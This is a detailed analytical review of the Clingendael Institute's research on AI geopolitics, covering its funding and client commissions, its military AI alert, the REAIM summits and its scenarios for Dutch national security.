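# The Clingendael Institute's work on AI geopolitics and governance

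## The institute, its AI researchers and its clients

The Netherlands Institute of International Relations "Clingendael" is a think tank and diplomatic academy in The Hague. It was formed in 1983 by the merger of five smaller institutes in the same field, according to Clingendael's *History*. It is a non-profit foundation with no ties to any political, activist, commercial or religious movement. Since the end of 2024, its researchers have written studies on artificial intelligence (AI), mainly about its implications for Dutch security and foreign policy. They wrote several of these for parts of the Dutch government.

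The academy teaches negotiation, mediation and other diplomatic skills. In 2025 it ran about 250 courses for some 3,500 people from 120 countries, according to Clingendael's annual report, *Towards a More Resilient Europe in an Uncertain World* (2026). Its diplomatic programmes now cover the safe use of AI at work, and it offers a specialised course on cyber and AI diplomacy. More than 70 researchers produced over 140 publications that year and gave four briefings to committees of the lower house of parliament. The institute's experts also comment in the media, and it publishes an online magazine, the *Clingendael Spectator*, according to Clingendael's *Mission and organisation*.

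In 2025 the institute had 116 employees and a turnover of €21.2 million from more than 600 projects, up from €12.7 million in 2021. It made a loss of €286,000 that year, partly because the Ministry of Foreign Affairs cut its activity grant, and management has responded by looking for clients among other ministries, local authorities, European bodies and companies. It is hard to work out how much of the institute's income comes from the Dutch state. An undated entry in the IATI Registry, a database on aid organisations, attributes over half the budget to the institute's own activities, but these presumably include paid studies for ministries. The financial summary in the annual report does not break turnover down by client. Even so, Transparify, which rates think tanks on openness about their funding, has given Clingendael five stars out of five.

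The institute's leaders come largely from Dutch government and diplomacy. Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, a former foreign minister and NATO secretary general, chairs the supervisory board, whose members include another former foreign minister and a retired lieutenant-general. In 2026 the institute named Bob Deen, then head of its Security Unit, to succeed Monika Sie Dhian Ho as general director from 1 July.

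### Who works on AI

Clingendael has three research units: EU and Global Affairs, Security, and Conflict Research. Most of the AI work belongs to the "Geopolitics of Technology and Digitalisation" programme in the EU and Global Affairs unit. Maaike Heijmans, a senior research fellow, leads the programme; papers up to 2025 give her name as Okano-Heijmans. Her usual co-author is Alexandre Ferreira Gomes, a research fellow. In *Decoding ChatGPT's Success* (2024), Gomes and Okano-Heijmans asked why OpenAI's chatbot had won its market and what Europe could learn. Jelle van den Wijngaard, also a research fellow, worked with them on *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), which sets out scenarios for Dutch national security. Elton Högklint, a research assistant studying for the master's degree that Leiden University runs with Clingendael, wrote *AI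 Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (2026) with Heijmans, and then *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) with Heijmans and Gomes.

The Security Unit contributes foresight methods and military knowledge. Koen Aartsma leads its work on strategic foresight, which involves developing several possible futures and testing policy against them, without predicting which will happen. In January 2026, his team published eight scenarios for the Netherlands up to 2040. It also contributes to the National Risk Assessment, on which the government will base its next security strategy. Erik Stijnman, an army lieutenant colonel on secondment, wrote the unit's June 2025 alert (a short policy paper) on military AI.

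The author notes in these papers list posts in international relations, technology policy and foresight, but none in machine learning. The researchers rely on outsiders for technical judgement, including the institute's General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Council, or GPAI Raad. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans thanked the council and a group called AI36 in December 2024 for comments on a draft, and Gomes and colleagues thanked both again in November 2025. The council is therefore some kind of review panel that serves more than one paper. Neither acknowledgement names a member of either group. This omission matters because a cloud company, a university laboratory and a ministry would comment quite differently on a draft about European dependence on American AI.

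### What a commission does to a study

The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), the Dutch civilian intelligence agency, and the Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), a regulator, were the clients for the 2024 brief and the 2025 scenarios. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans announced a series of three papers on OpenAI's success, Europe's position in general-purpose AI, and the consequences for Dutch national security, which the 2025 scenarios cover. The AIVD put *Decoding ChatGPT's Success* (2024) on its website.

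The Ministry of Foreign Affairs commissioned the April 2026 comparison of four countries' AI strategies. It had a practical need for the comparison because the cabinet had told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, in a 2025 letter that an international AI strategy was on its way.

All three studies carry a disclaimer that responsibility for content and opinions "rests solely with the authors". The April 2026 report adds that nothing in it amounts to an endorsement by the ministry. Such disclaimers let the client circulate a study without anyone taking its recommendations for government policy, and the authors can still claim to have used their own judgement. They are weak evidence of independence, because they don't show who chose the question, whether the client read a draft, or what changed afterwards.

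Commissions most clearly affect the questions researchers ask. Gomes and colleagues asked how AI might threaten or strengthen the Netherlands' six national security interests, as listed in the government's 2023 security strategy. This is a sensible way to be useful to an intelligence service, but it leaves no obvious place in the analysis for harms outside the government's list. Heijmans and colleagues started from a strategy that the ministry was already preparing, so they looked for foreign practices worth borrowing and did not ask whether the Netherlands needs an AI diplomacy. They acknowledge this limit and describe the study as exploratory.

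Gomes and Okano-Heijmans warn that criminals or hostile states could use AI to make deepfakes and write malware, citing a 2024 paper by the AIVD and the RDI, the two clients. The warning may well be right, but because it relies on the clients' own paper, the brief is not independent support for the AIVD's view of the threat.

There is less sign that clients influence the conclusions. In a report partly for a regulator, Clingendael researchers predicted that a central yardstick of the EU's AI law would soon be useless, a passage that also appears in the institute's *Baseline and trajectory of AI*. They also called for Dutch and European research spending of at least 3 per cent of GDP, which no government would find convenient. Named researchers with reputations to protect are unlikely to sign what they think is false, and anyone can check a published study against its footnotes. It is harder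 to detect the effect of clients on which studies never get done. A critical study of how the Dutch intelligence services use AI, for example, would probably need a different funder.

The institute also has its own interests. Heijmans and colleagues advise the Netherlands to build on "the renowned diplomatic academy at Clingendael Institute", whose work they think could expand to include AI capacity building. The academy does have the contacts, but the institute was advising a ministry to make more use of its services while that ministry was cutting its grant.

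### PROGRESS and the other institute in The Hague

Government funding for this research includes single assignments and PROGRESS, a multi-year programme on foreign and security policy. The Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence finance PROGRESS together, and Clingendael carries it out with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). Clingendael says such long frameworks give its core research stability and independence. The claim has some merit, because one unwelcome paper does not end the funding under a multi-year budget, but the money still comes from the two ministries whose policies the researchers study.

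HCSS is a separate think tank with its own staff and publications, but it is easy to confuse with Clingendael because both work in the same city for the same ministries. The difference matters on military AI because the Foreign Ministry asked HCSS, not Clingendael, to act as secretariat of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), according to HCSS's *AI’s Impact on Military Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2026).

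The two institutes bring researchers and officials together once a year for a "Dag van PROGRESS". The meeting of 26 November 2026 was about how AI and other technologies affect policy and research. Willemsen (2026) explains the choice of theme in *AI op het wereldtoneel en verantwoord AI-gebruik centraal tijdens 'Dag van Progress'*. AI changes the balance between states, as well as their military capabilities and economic competitiveness, and raises questions about society's resilience, so the two ministries want to manage the opportunities and risks. AI also changes how think tanks work.

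Clingendael already had some experience of using AI in research. Its researchers used an in-house AI model to look for anti-Western narratives in more than 600,000 messages on X, and in 2025 the institute set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text or images. For 2026 it planned to discuss the ethical use of AI in research with its main partners. That discussion bears on the quality of its studies, and a ministry that pays for expert judgement has reason to ask how much of the reading and drafting a language model did.

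### The ideas behind the studies

A few concepts recur in nearly every paper. The most basic is the *general-purpose model*, a system such as the one behind ChatGPT that can write, translate, program and answer questions. A *narrow* system does one task, such as recognising objects in a photograph. Clingendael uses these terms inconsistently. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans defined general-purpose AI by contrast with narrow AI. A year later the same two authors, with Aartsma and van den Wijngaard, classed all recent breakthroughs, including chatbots, as "narrow AI" and excluded artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most tasks) from their study. The earlier usage is better, because the later one puts a system that drafts contracts and writes software in the same class as one that reads number plates, and makes general intelligence look further away than it is.

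A trained model turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*. The developer of a *closed*, or proprietary, model keeps the weights and sells access. Customers' data normally goes to servers the developer controls, and the developer can change the model, raise the price or cut customers off. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines. Clingendael's reports usually call such models "open-source", although strictly that term also requires releasing code and information about the training data.

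Gomes and colleagues see open models as a way for Europe to depend less on a few American companies, but also as a security risk, because wider availability makes misuse easier, including for cyberattacks and in biotechnology. A foreign model may have hidden vulnerabilities or built-in bias even when it runs on a Dutch server. In the full text of the March 2026 brief, Clingendael (2026) favors openness and calls alternatives to "monopolistic proprietary models" critical.

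*Agentic AI* plans and acts towards a goal without a human command for each step. For example, an agent can book a flight, while a chatbot might only suggest one. Gomes and colleagues expect such systems to make AI less predictable. They also point to the difficulty courts face in working out who is liable when software makes a decision.

*Compute*, short for computing power, is the physical side of AI. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and the electricity and capital to run them. A state can therefore buy compute, build it, or deny it to a rival. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans divide the supply chain into chips, infrastructure, foundation models and applications, and find American firms strong in every layer. Europe's strongest asset is the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines chipmakers need for advanced chips. They conclude that Europe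 should become "indispensable" at a few points in the chain rather than compete everywhere, an idea that returns in the later papers.

*Digital sovereignty* is a state's ability to run and govern its digital systems without depending on foreign powers or companies. It comes in degrees. A ministry that moves from an American chatbot to an open-weight model on its own servers gains control over its data and which version of the model it uses. But the chips in those servers will probably still be designed in America.

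The *EU AI Act* is the European Union's general law on AI. It sorts applications by the risk they pose to people's safety and rights, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, the date given in Clingendael's ChatGPT brief, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the month given in its scenario report. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so is subject to extra duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. Clingendael's authors expect this threshold to become "useless" because developers keep getting more out of each operation, so a future model could match today's regulated ones and stay below the threshold. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that capability does not rise in a straight line with compute. The point is sound, but "useless" goes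 too far, since the European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it.

### Main publications on AI

The AI papers grew out of earlier work on digital dependence. Heijmans and Gomes published a brief in November 2023 on matching Dutch digital strengths to partner countries' needs, and a paper in March 2024 on Europe's reliance on foreign cloud services. In 2025 the technology programme also published work on AI chips as an instrument of power. PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted the June 2025 military alert for a Brussels audience. The main AI studies draw on documents, press reports and conversations with experts.

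| Date | Publication | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gomes and Okano-Heijmans, on ChatGPT's success | Case study of one company, from press reports and company statements |
| June 2025 | Stijnman's alert on military AI | Policy argument from the war in Ukraine and Chinese practice |
| November 2025 | Gomes and colleagues, on national security | Expert interviews, literature and a scenario workshop |
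| 18 March 2026 | Högklint and Heijmans, on AI partnerships | Overview of Dutch strengths and partner countries' needs |
| 2 April 2026 | Heijmans and colleagues, on four countries' strategies | Comparison of policy documents and institutions |

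## Military AI: lessons drawn from Ukraine and China, and the REAIM summits

Clingendael's main paper on military AI, *ReArm Europe* (June 2025), is only a few pages long. In it, Erik Stijnman, the army officer on secondment to the Security Unit, reviewed the EU's rearmament plan and found that it had no workable strategy for using AI in the next few years. He advised European armies to start by using AI to connect the weapons they already own. The Dutch government has led an international effort on the responsible use of military AI through the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, but Clingendael has had little to do with them.

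### The case for acting before 2030

Stijnman (2025) starts from a December 2024 warning by Rear Admiral Reesink, director of the Dutch military intelligence agency. Reesink said that Russia's supplies of weapons and munitions were growing faster than NATO's, despite heavy losses in Ukraine, and that Russia could be ready for an armed conflict with NATO before 2030. In March 2025 the EU published a White Paper on defence readiness and the ReArm Europe plan, under which member states could spend €800 billion more on defence. Stijnman accepts the spending but objects that much of the equipment will enter service after 2030 even if procurement goes well, which might be too late.

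Both of Stijnman's premises are less certain than he makes them sound. Reesink described war readiness before 2030 as one of the scenarios he considers. The German think tank SWP reported after NATO's June 2025 summit that European intelligence agencies expected Russia to be able to wage a conventional war on Europe in about five years, which means around 2030, not clearly before. Stijnman also gives no figure for how much equipment will come late, and Clingendael's web summary changed his "much" to "most". Still, a real chance of war before the deliveries would be enough reason to look for improvements that don't depend on new equipment.

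He thinks that AI could supply them and that the EU has missed this. The White Paper calls AI a disruptive innovation, yet lists it as just one of seven critical capabilities. Stijnman infers that the EU only partly understands what AI does for the other six. The list is weak evidence for that, since planners can list AI separately and still use it for the others.

### Connecting existing weapons

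The alert's central idea comes from a 1990 article by management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark on why established firms fail when their product seems to have changed very little. They separated a product's components from its *architecture*, the way the components work together. A portable fan has roughly the same blades and motor as a ceiling fan, but a company that has only made ceiling fans may struggle to design a portable one. Henderson and Clark used the term *architectural innovation* for a change in how the components work together that leaves the components themselves much the same.

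Stijnman uses the idea to distinguish two roles for AI. It has a *disruptive effect* when it links existing systems, such as air defence, artillery, drones and ammunition resupply, so that they work better together. The weapons themselves hardly change. AI is a *disruptive technology* when it adds a new component that provides a new service. He puts generative AI in this second category, with examples such as a battle plan that updates itself as intelligence comes in.

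He recommends the first role for the years up to 2030 and the second for later. Clingendael's web summary mistakenly reverses the order, recommending AI "as a disruptive technology" for the short term.

The distinction is useful, but the two categories overlap. He lists ammunition resupply among his examples of a disruptive effect, but lists distributing artillery shells according to a model's forecast of demand among his examples of a disruptive technology. A language model can also connect databases if officers use it to query several at once.

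Stijnman could have made more of the other half of Henderson and Clark's argument, which is that established firms miss architectural changes because they have organised their departments and expertise around the old design. Armed forces are likely to have the same trouble, because they have separate branches for artillery and air defence, and each European country buys its own equipment. Making this point would have strengthened his case for outside coordination.

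### Ukraine and China

Stijnman uses Ukraine as his example of the disruptive effect. Its defence industry trains small AI models on small datasets for specific equipment such as drones. The drones' rotors, batteries and sensors have improved only gradually, but the drones now feed into DELTA, a cloud-based system that collects battlefield data and shares it between units. He writes that Ukrainian forces needed 12 to 48 hours to identify and engage a new target before 2022, and now need 3 to 15 minutes.

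Stijnman writes that China is pursuing both roles. Like Ukraine, it is investing in small models that shorten the time from detection to attack, but it is also exploring large language models for command staff. A virtual assistant would work with existing command systems, help plan tasks and give a commander automatically generated plans in near-real time. Stijnman adds that this should allow commanders to run psychological operations almost as quickly. His source is an article about new Chinese products in *Defense One*, an American trade publication. The article is evidence of what Chinese developers want to build, but it contains little about what Chinese officers can do with these products.

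Stijnman concludes from the two cases that Europe should copy Ukraine first and that generative AI can follow after 2030. He says the European Defence Agency, the EU body for military cooperation, should coordinate the work, because individual arms companies cannot be expected to solve the problem of incompatible systems. He does not specify in the alert which weapons should come first, what data standard they should share or what the work would cost. He also does not explain why an EU agency should lead rather than NATO, when Reesink warns about a war with NATO and Stijnman's own footnote on DELTA links to a NATO page about testing it at an allied exercise.

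### How much of the gain came from AI

The timing figures are the most striking evidence in the alert, but they have no footnote. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, supports the general picture. It reports that tools such as DELTA have cut the decision loop "from days to minutes" by scanning footage and showing commanders processed targets instead of raw data.

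Neither Stijnman nor the Ifri study separates AI's contribution from the other changes after 2022. Ukraine now has satellite internet, software that passes targets to artillery, and far more drones watching the front. Any of these would shorten the delay even without machine learning. A better test would compare units that use DELTA with and without automatic target recognition.

The AI on the drones themselves mostly helps them hit their targets and has little effect on the hours between detection and attack. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a small computer and camera that take over from the pilot for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Some of these devices use simple computer vision that follows contrast in the image and needs no training. Overall, Kostiuk and colleagues find that AI in Ukraine speeds up processes but does not make the decisions.

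If most of the gain came from drones and networks, Stijnman's advice to connect existing weapons still holds, but it is more about sharing data than about AI. The Ifri study also shows that connecting them is hard. Developers add the guidance computers to a drone's standard electronics, much as the architectural idea would suggest, but they have to tune each one to a particular airframe, and crews cannot swap them in the field. Coordination between air and ground robots is still "rudimentary" after four years of war. Stijnman does not discuss jamming, although Russia attacks the links that a connected force depends on. At the height of the 2023 offensive, Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur guided shells from 70 to 6 per cent.

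### Language models at war before 2030

The advice to leave generative AI until after 2030 soon became outdated. On 3 January 2026, American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Press reports in the following weeks, summarised by the Australian Army's site The Cove, confirmed that the US military had a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, on its classified networks. According to The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, American forces combined Claude with Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to find and rank targets in Venezuela and Iran. Singh (2026), an analyst at an Indian defence institute, writes that commanders could query datasets and get immediate tactical guidance. Stijnman described a similar staff assistant as a Chinese ambition.

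It is much less clear how well the models worked. Many accounts repeat that the United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, but that count doesn't show how many were the right targets or what the language model added. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that the extent of AI use in Iran is unknown.

The forecast that armed forces could use generative AI only "after 2030" was wrong within a year. The order of priorities is easier to defend, because Maven is mainly a platform for bringing data together, and the Americans added a language model once it could already do this. A European army whose radars and guns cannot exchange data would get much less from the same model. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House, so data integration and the adoption of generative AI may overlap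 in Europe as well.

Dependence on a supplier is another reason for caution, and it fits Clingendael's wider concern with digital sovereignty better than timing does. On 4 March 2026, days into the Iran war, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems*. If Washington can fall out with an American supplier during a campaign, a European army that relies on the same company is even more exposed. Despite these reasons for caution, an army could try out the routine uses on Stijnman's list now, such as automated invoices, at little risk.

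### Three REAIM summits

While Stijnman writes about how to make armies more effective, the REAIM summits deal with how armies can use AI lawfully and under human control. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host and some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands. The founders wanted a broader discussion than that of the United Nations expert group in Geneva, which deals only with lethal autonomous weapons. Each summit has produced a legally non-binding text.

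| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The Call to Action was very broad and mostly encouraged further dialogue. The Blueprint went further by encouraging legal reviews of new military AI, and states that endorsed it agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a research school in Singapore, complained that the Blueprint gave no guidance on implementation and committed nobody to paying for it.

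The Pathways are more practical. Endorsing states are invited to train operators before they use a system, test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails and appoint a national official for responsible AI (REAIM, 2026). Decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The Pathways also include measures between states, such as crisis communication to prevent accidental escalation. Many of the verbs are soft ("consider", "encourage"), and states share information only where national security allows.

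Fewer states endorsed the Pathways than either of the earlier texts. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, and delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* later listed 45 endorsing states, including Ukraine, France and the United Kingdom but not Poland or the three Baltic states. Those four have much to fear from Russia and depend heavily on American protection. Either could explain their absence, though Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed the text.

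A fourth summit was uncertain when RSIS published *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), three weeks after the A Coruña summit. Part of the work has moved to the UN General Assembly, where the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The Geneva expert group's mandate runs out at the end of 2026. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states may be missing a chance to bring together the debates on autonomous weapons and military AI.

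### The Global Commission and its secretariat

The Dutch government also used the first summit to launch the Global Commission, GC REAIM. Its chair was Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, and its 17 other members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), came out in September 2025. The title refers to the idea that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, instead of checking for them at the end. The commissioners made five core recommendations:

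- anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law;
- agree, in legally binding form, that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons;
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility over a system's whole life, with training and rigorous testing;
- set up a permanent international dialogue that includes industry and civil society;
- create a central network of experts to help states that lack the knowledge.

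Harjani and his colleague Mei Ching Liu found only the first and third of these in the Pathways. Their judgment is slightly harsh on the expert network, since the Pathways do mention regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs. The omission of human control over nuclear weapons matters more, because the 2024 Blueprint had included it. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states that want no conditions on their arsenals. This cannot be the whole explanation, as the United States had endorsed the Blueprint with that clause.

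Three HCSS staff members made up the commission's secretariat. Clingendael is not listed among the organisations that supported the commission's meetings. The day before the A Coruña summit, HCSS also held a workshop there on putting responsible practice into effect.

### Clingendael's earlier work on autonomous weapons

Clingendael contributed to this debate before REAIM existed. In November 2019 it hosted an expert session on autonomous weapons, which its researchers Klijn and Okano-Heijmans drew on for *Managing RAS*, a paper published in March 2020 as part of an HCSS project for the Dutch army. They judged a binding treaty unlikely because states could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, relations between the great powers were poor, and private companies were developing the technology faster than diplomats could negotiate. The paper recommended voluntary arrangements alongside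 the UN talks, including "trusted communities" in which officials, companies, lawyers and researchers would work out principles together.

REAIM looks much like this approach, although there is no sign that the paper influenced it. The paper also warned that voluntary agreements are easy to ignore or quit and may not survive a change of political leadership. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts under President Biden and declined the third under President Trump.

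Their account of where the problems lie has dated more. They considered automation controversial mainly where a system uses force with little or no human involvement, so they did not count software that only informs a human decision among the difficult cases. In 2026 the argument is largely about such software, because an officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day may exercise very little judgment over each one.

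Clingendael's magazine, the *Spectator*, has also published outside authors on the subject. They include Daan Kayser, who works on autonomous weapons for the peace organisation PAX, and Bauer (2020), whose *New technologies and armament* warned of an "illusion of human control". The institute's recent reports present REAIM mainly as an asset for Dutch diplomacy.

### Effectiveness and responsible use

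Stijnman does not mention the laws of war, testing or human control. The case for his priority is that an army that cannot deter or stop an invasion protects nobody, and that European restraint would not bind Russia. AI can also help commanders limit harm to civilians, as Brekelmans (2026) said as Dutch defence minister in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*. He opened the speech, given at A Coruña, with Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, and later said that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control is unacceptable.

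The case for putting responsible use first is based on how the systems fail. A speaker on Europe Inside Out, a podcast by the think tank Carnegie Europe, described much of today's military AI as brittle and noisy, and saw the danger in people trusting it too much and making decisions at the machine's pace. Cutting the time from detection to attack from 12 hours to 3 minutes mostly removes delay, but it also removes time in which somebody could have noticed a mistake.

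The two priorities overlap considerably. A system that picks the wrong targets is both ineffective and unlawful, and soldiers will not rely on equipment they haven't tested. The priorities conflict over timing, because legal reviews, trials and training take months or years that Stijnman thinks Europe may not have. His own sequence would ease this conflict, because an army can test whether a radar passes the right coordinates to a gun far more easily than whether a language model's battle plan is sound. That difference is a better reason than the date for keeping generative AI away from targeting for now.

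## Scenarios for AI and Dutch national security

On 3 November 2025, Gomes and colleagues published three scenarios for how AI could affect Dutch national security over the next three to five years, in the study that the AIVD and the RDI commissioned. In the first, freely downloadable models strengthen terrorists and criminals. In the second, agentic AI upsets the labour market and the military balance. In the third, Europe depends wholly on American or Chinese systems. They call these scenarios "Plausible Tomorrows" and draw seven recommendations from them, but don't estimate how likely each scenario is.

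### From interviews to scenarios

The researchers first drew ten findings about the state of AI from expert interviews and a literature review. They also held a scenario workshop at Clingendael with people from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI sector. One footnote dates the workshop to 8 April 2025, but the rest of the text puts it in May. This may be a slip, or there may have been two meetings. The paper doesn't name the participants or give their number, so it is hard to tell whose views the scenarios reflect.

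Several of the ten findings are about power. The United States and China treat AI as a strategic race, and a newcomer can catch up either by spending heavily, as xAI did, or by using its resources efficiently, as DeepSeek did. Others are about security, such as the misuse of open models, hidden flaws in foreign models and the unpredictability of agents. The list also covers expected breakthroughs from systems other than language models and the lasting constraint of demand for electricity and water. It describes prediction as "impossible" because nobody knows how mature the technology is, yet it includes a prediction that regulation based on computing power will be useless "within a short time span".

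The workshop used two uncertainties: whether the Netherlands and the EU have access to the newest AI, and how widespread AI becomes. The second depends largely on whether AI agents do what companies promise. Combining the two gives four quadrants, and participants also considered how available open models would be in each.

| | AI less ubiquitous | AI more ubiquitous |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to the newest AI** | Open models dominate and everyone has them (scenario 1) | Agents spread fast and many countries compete (scenario 2) |
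| **No access** | American and Chinese closed models lead a slower market (left out) | Only the US and China have advanced AI (scenario 3) |

The paper leaves out the quadrant considered closest to the present in order to stretch readers' thinking. That is a normal choice in foresight, but it leaves readers without a baseline for judging the other three. The paper mentions a bursting AI bubble only in a footnote, although that would be the hardest test of its call for heavy investment.

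More seriously, the access axis confuses use with control. Anyone in the Netherlands could use the newest American chatbots in 2025, yet the paper places the present in the half without access. In the third scenario, American AI is widespread in Dutch homes and offices. In both cases, the Dutch lack control over the systems. A country can buy access, but to have control it needs its own models, or open ones, and the computers to run them.

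### Three futures

The first scenario is called "AI Lights Up the Port of Rotterdam". Open models have become dominant, although AI has improved more slowly than some hoped. A swarm of drones, steered by software that keeps changing their route to avoid jamming, hits five container ships. The drones carry Cobra 5s, illegal fireworks as powerful as a hand grenade, and the police don't know who sent them. Deepfakes spread through the campaign for the 2029 European elections, and a Danish politician expects the attack to win him votes for mass camera surveillance. Small groups thus gain abilities that only states used to have, and frightened governments then restrict everyone's freedom. Dutch companies also benefit from open models, which they use in farming and health technology.

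The port attack depends less on open general-purpose models than the study suggests. Drones in Ukraine already find their targets with small on-board computers and simple computer vision. Cyberattacks are a better example of the risk from open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), a joint statement with the police and five other Dutch bodies, warns that AI is making cyberattacks larger and more complex. The warning fits the scenario, but it is about AI in general, not open models, and the AIVD was a client for the study.

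In "A Fragile Power (Im)Balance", AI agents are everywhere and no technological lead lasts. The United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap energy weapon that disables missiles. China copies it within weeks and passes it to Russia, making Ukraine's attack drones obsolete. The Dutch government blocks a hostile bid by Google's parent company for rAIdar, a fictional Dutch radar firm. Agents also replace junior lawyers, designers and programmers. Because most of the profits leave the EU, governments must either raise income tax or cut welfare just as more people need it. But automated triage halves the wait for a first diagnosis in Dutch hospitals.

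The budget squeeze is the most carefully argued part of this scenario. The military part is weaker, because a new energy weapon could upset the balance whether or not AI agents had spread.

The third scenario, "White Flag Festival", begins in late 2025, within weeks of publication. President Trump makes the EU choose between American and Chinese technology. The EU chooses American technology, gives up most of its ethical rules for AI and later drops a tax on AI products when he threatens to leave NATO. Russia depends on China, which uses software "security updates" to take control of Russian industry. In each case, a supplier that can change or withdraw a critical system uses this power to get its way on other matters. Europe notices how dependent it is too late to do anything about it.

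The story ends with a Dutch blackout after an upgrade to household robots drives up demand for electricity. This illustrates dependence poorly, since European robots would need power too. The forced choice has not happened so far. In November 2026 the Dutch cabinet was still seeking "stable and predictable relations" with both powers (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*). But it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and computing power.

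### Scores without probabilities

Gomes and colleagues rate how badly each scenario would affect the six interests in the Dutch security strategy.

| Scenario | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: open models | None | Territory, physical safety, economy, ecology, social and political stability | International legal order |
| 2: agentic AI | Ecology, social and political stability, international legal order | Territory, physical safety, economy | None |
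| 3: dependence | All six interests | None | None |

The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at the ratings, and the only "low" contradicts its text. In the first scenario, autonomous weapons spread beyond armies, states become more willing to strike first, and countries ignore existing norms. The paper concludes that this "undermines the Netherlands' capacity to uphold the international legal order". The "low" may reflect the other half of this interest, the country's ability to act independently, which holds up better when the Dutch have their own AI. But the paper doesn't say so, and "medium" would have been easier to defend. The "high" for ecological security in the third scenario also lacks support, because the analysis of that scenario barely mentions the environment.

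The table scores only the scenarios' impact, not their likelihood. The third scenario scores high throughout, but it is not necessarily the greatest risk, because a severe and very unlikely future can deserve less attention than a moderate and likely one. The paper rejects forecasting as "impossible as well as detrimental", and it is right that a precise figure would give false confidence. Scenarios can still show where a policy would fail, which a single forecast might hide.

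Even rough odds would have helped, though, because a remedy for one scenario can make another worse. The paper recommends more shared and open digital infrastructure, which would protect Europe against the dependence described in the third scenario, but powerful open models also arm the attackers in the first. A minister deciding how much to spend on open models needs some idea of which danger is more likely.

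### How far open models lag

The first scenario assumes that open models are good enough to dominate, while the third assumes that they are "significantly inferior" to closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher and author Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

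The lag grows each day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap is not closing steadily. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

Three months is probably at the low end. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which would make open models look better on public tests than they are. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger closed models they haven't released.

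Open models have therefore not become dominant. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. But the first scenario doesn't depend on open models being dominant. If attackers can download a model nearly as good as the best within a few months, defenders have only those months to prepare.

The same figures make the third scenario less likely in its extreme form. If Washington cut Europe off tomorrow, European users could fall back on models that are a few months old, provided they had the chips and data centres to run them. They would still depend on others for the next version. The best of these models is Chinese, and its maker could stop publishing weights at any time.

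### The exclusion of general AI

Gomes and colleagues left artificial general intelligence out of their study and called the AI systems of 2025 "narrow". That label was already doubtful then and is plainly wrong for the models of late 2026. One model can now answer questions, write software and break into computer systems. Epoch AI also compares models on an index that combines many different tests, which would make little sense for narrow systems.

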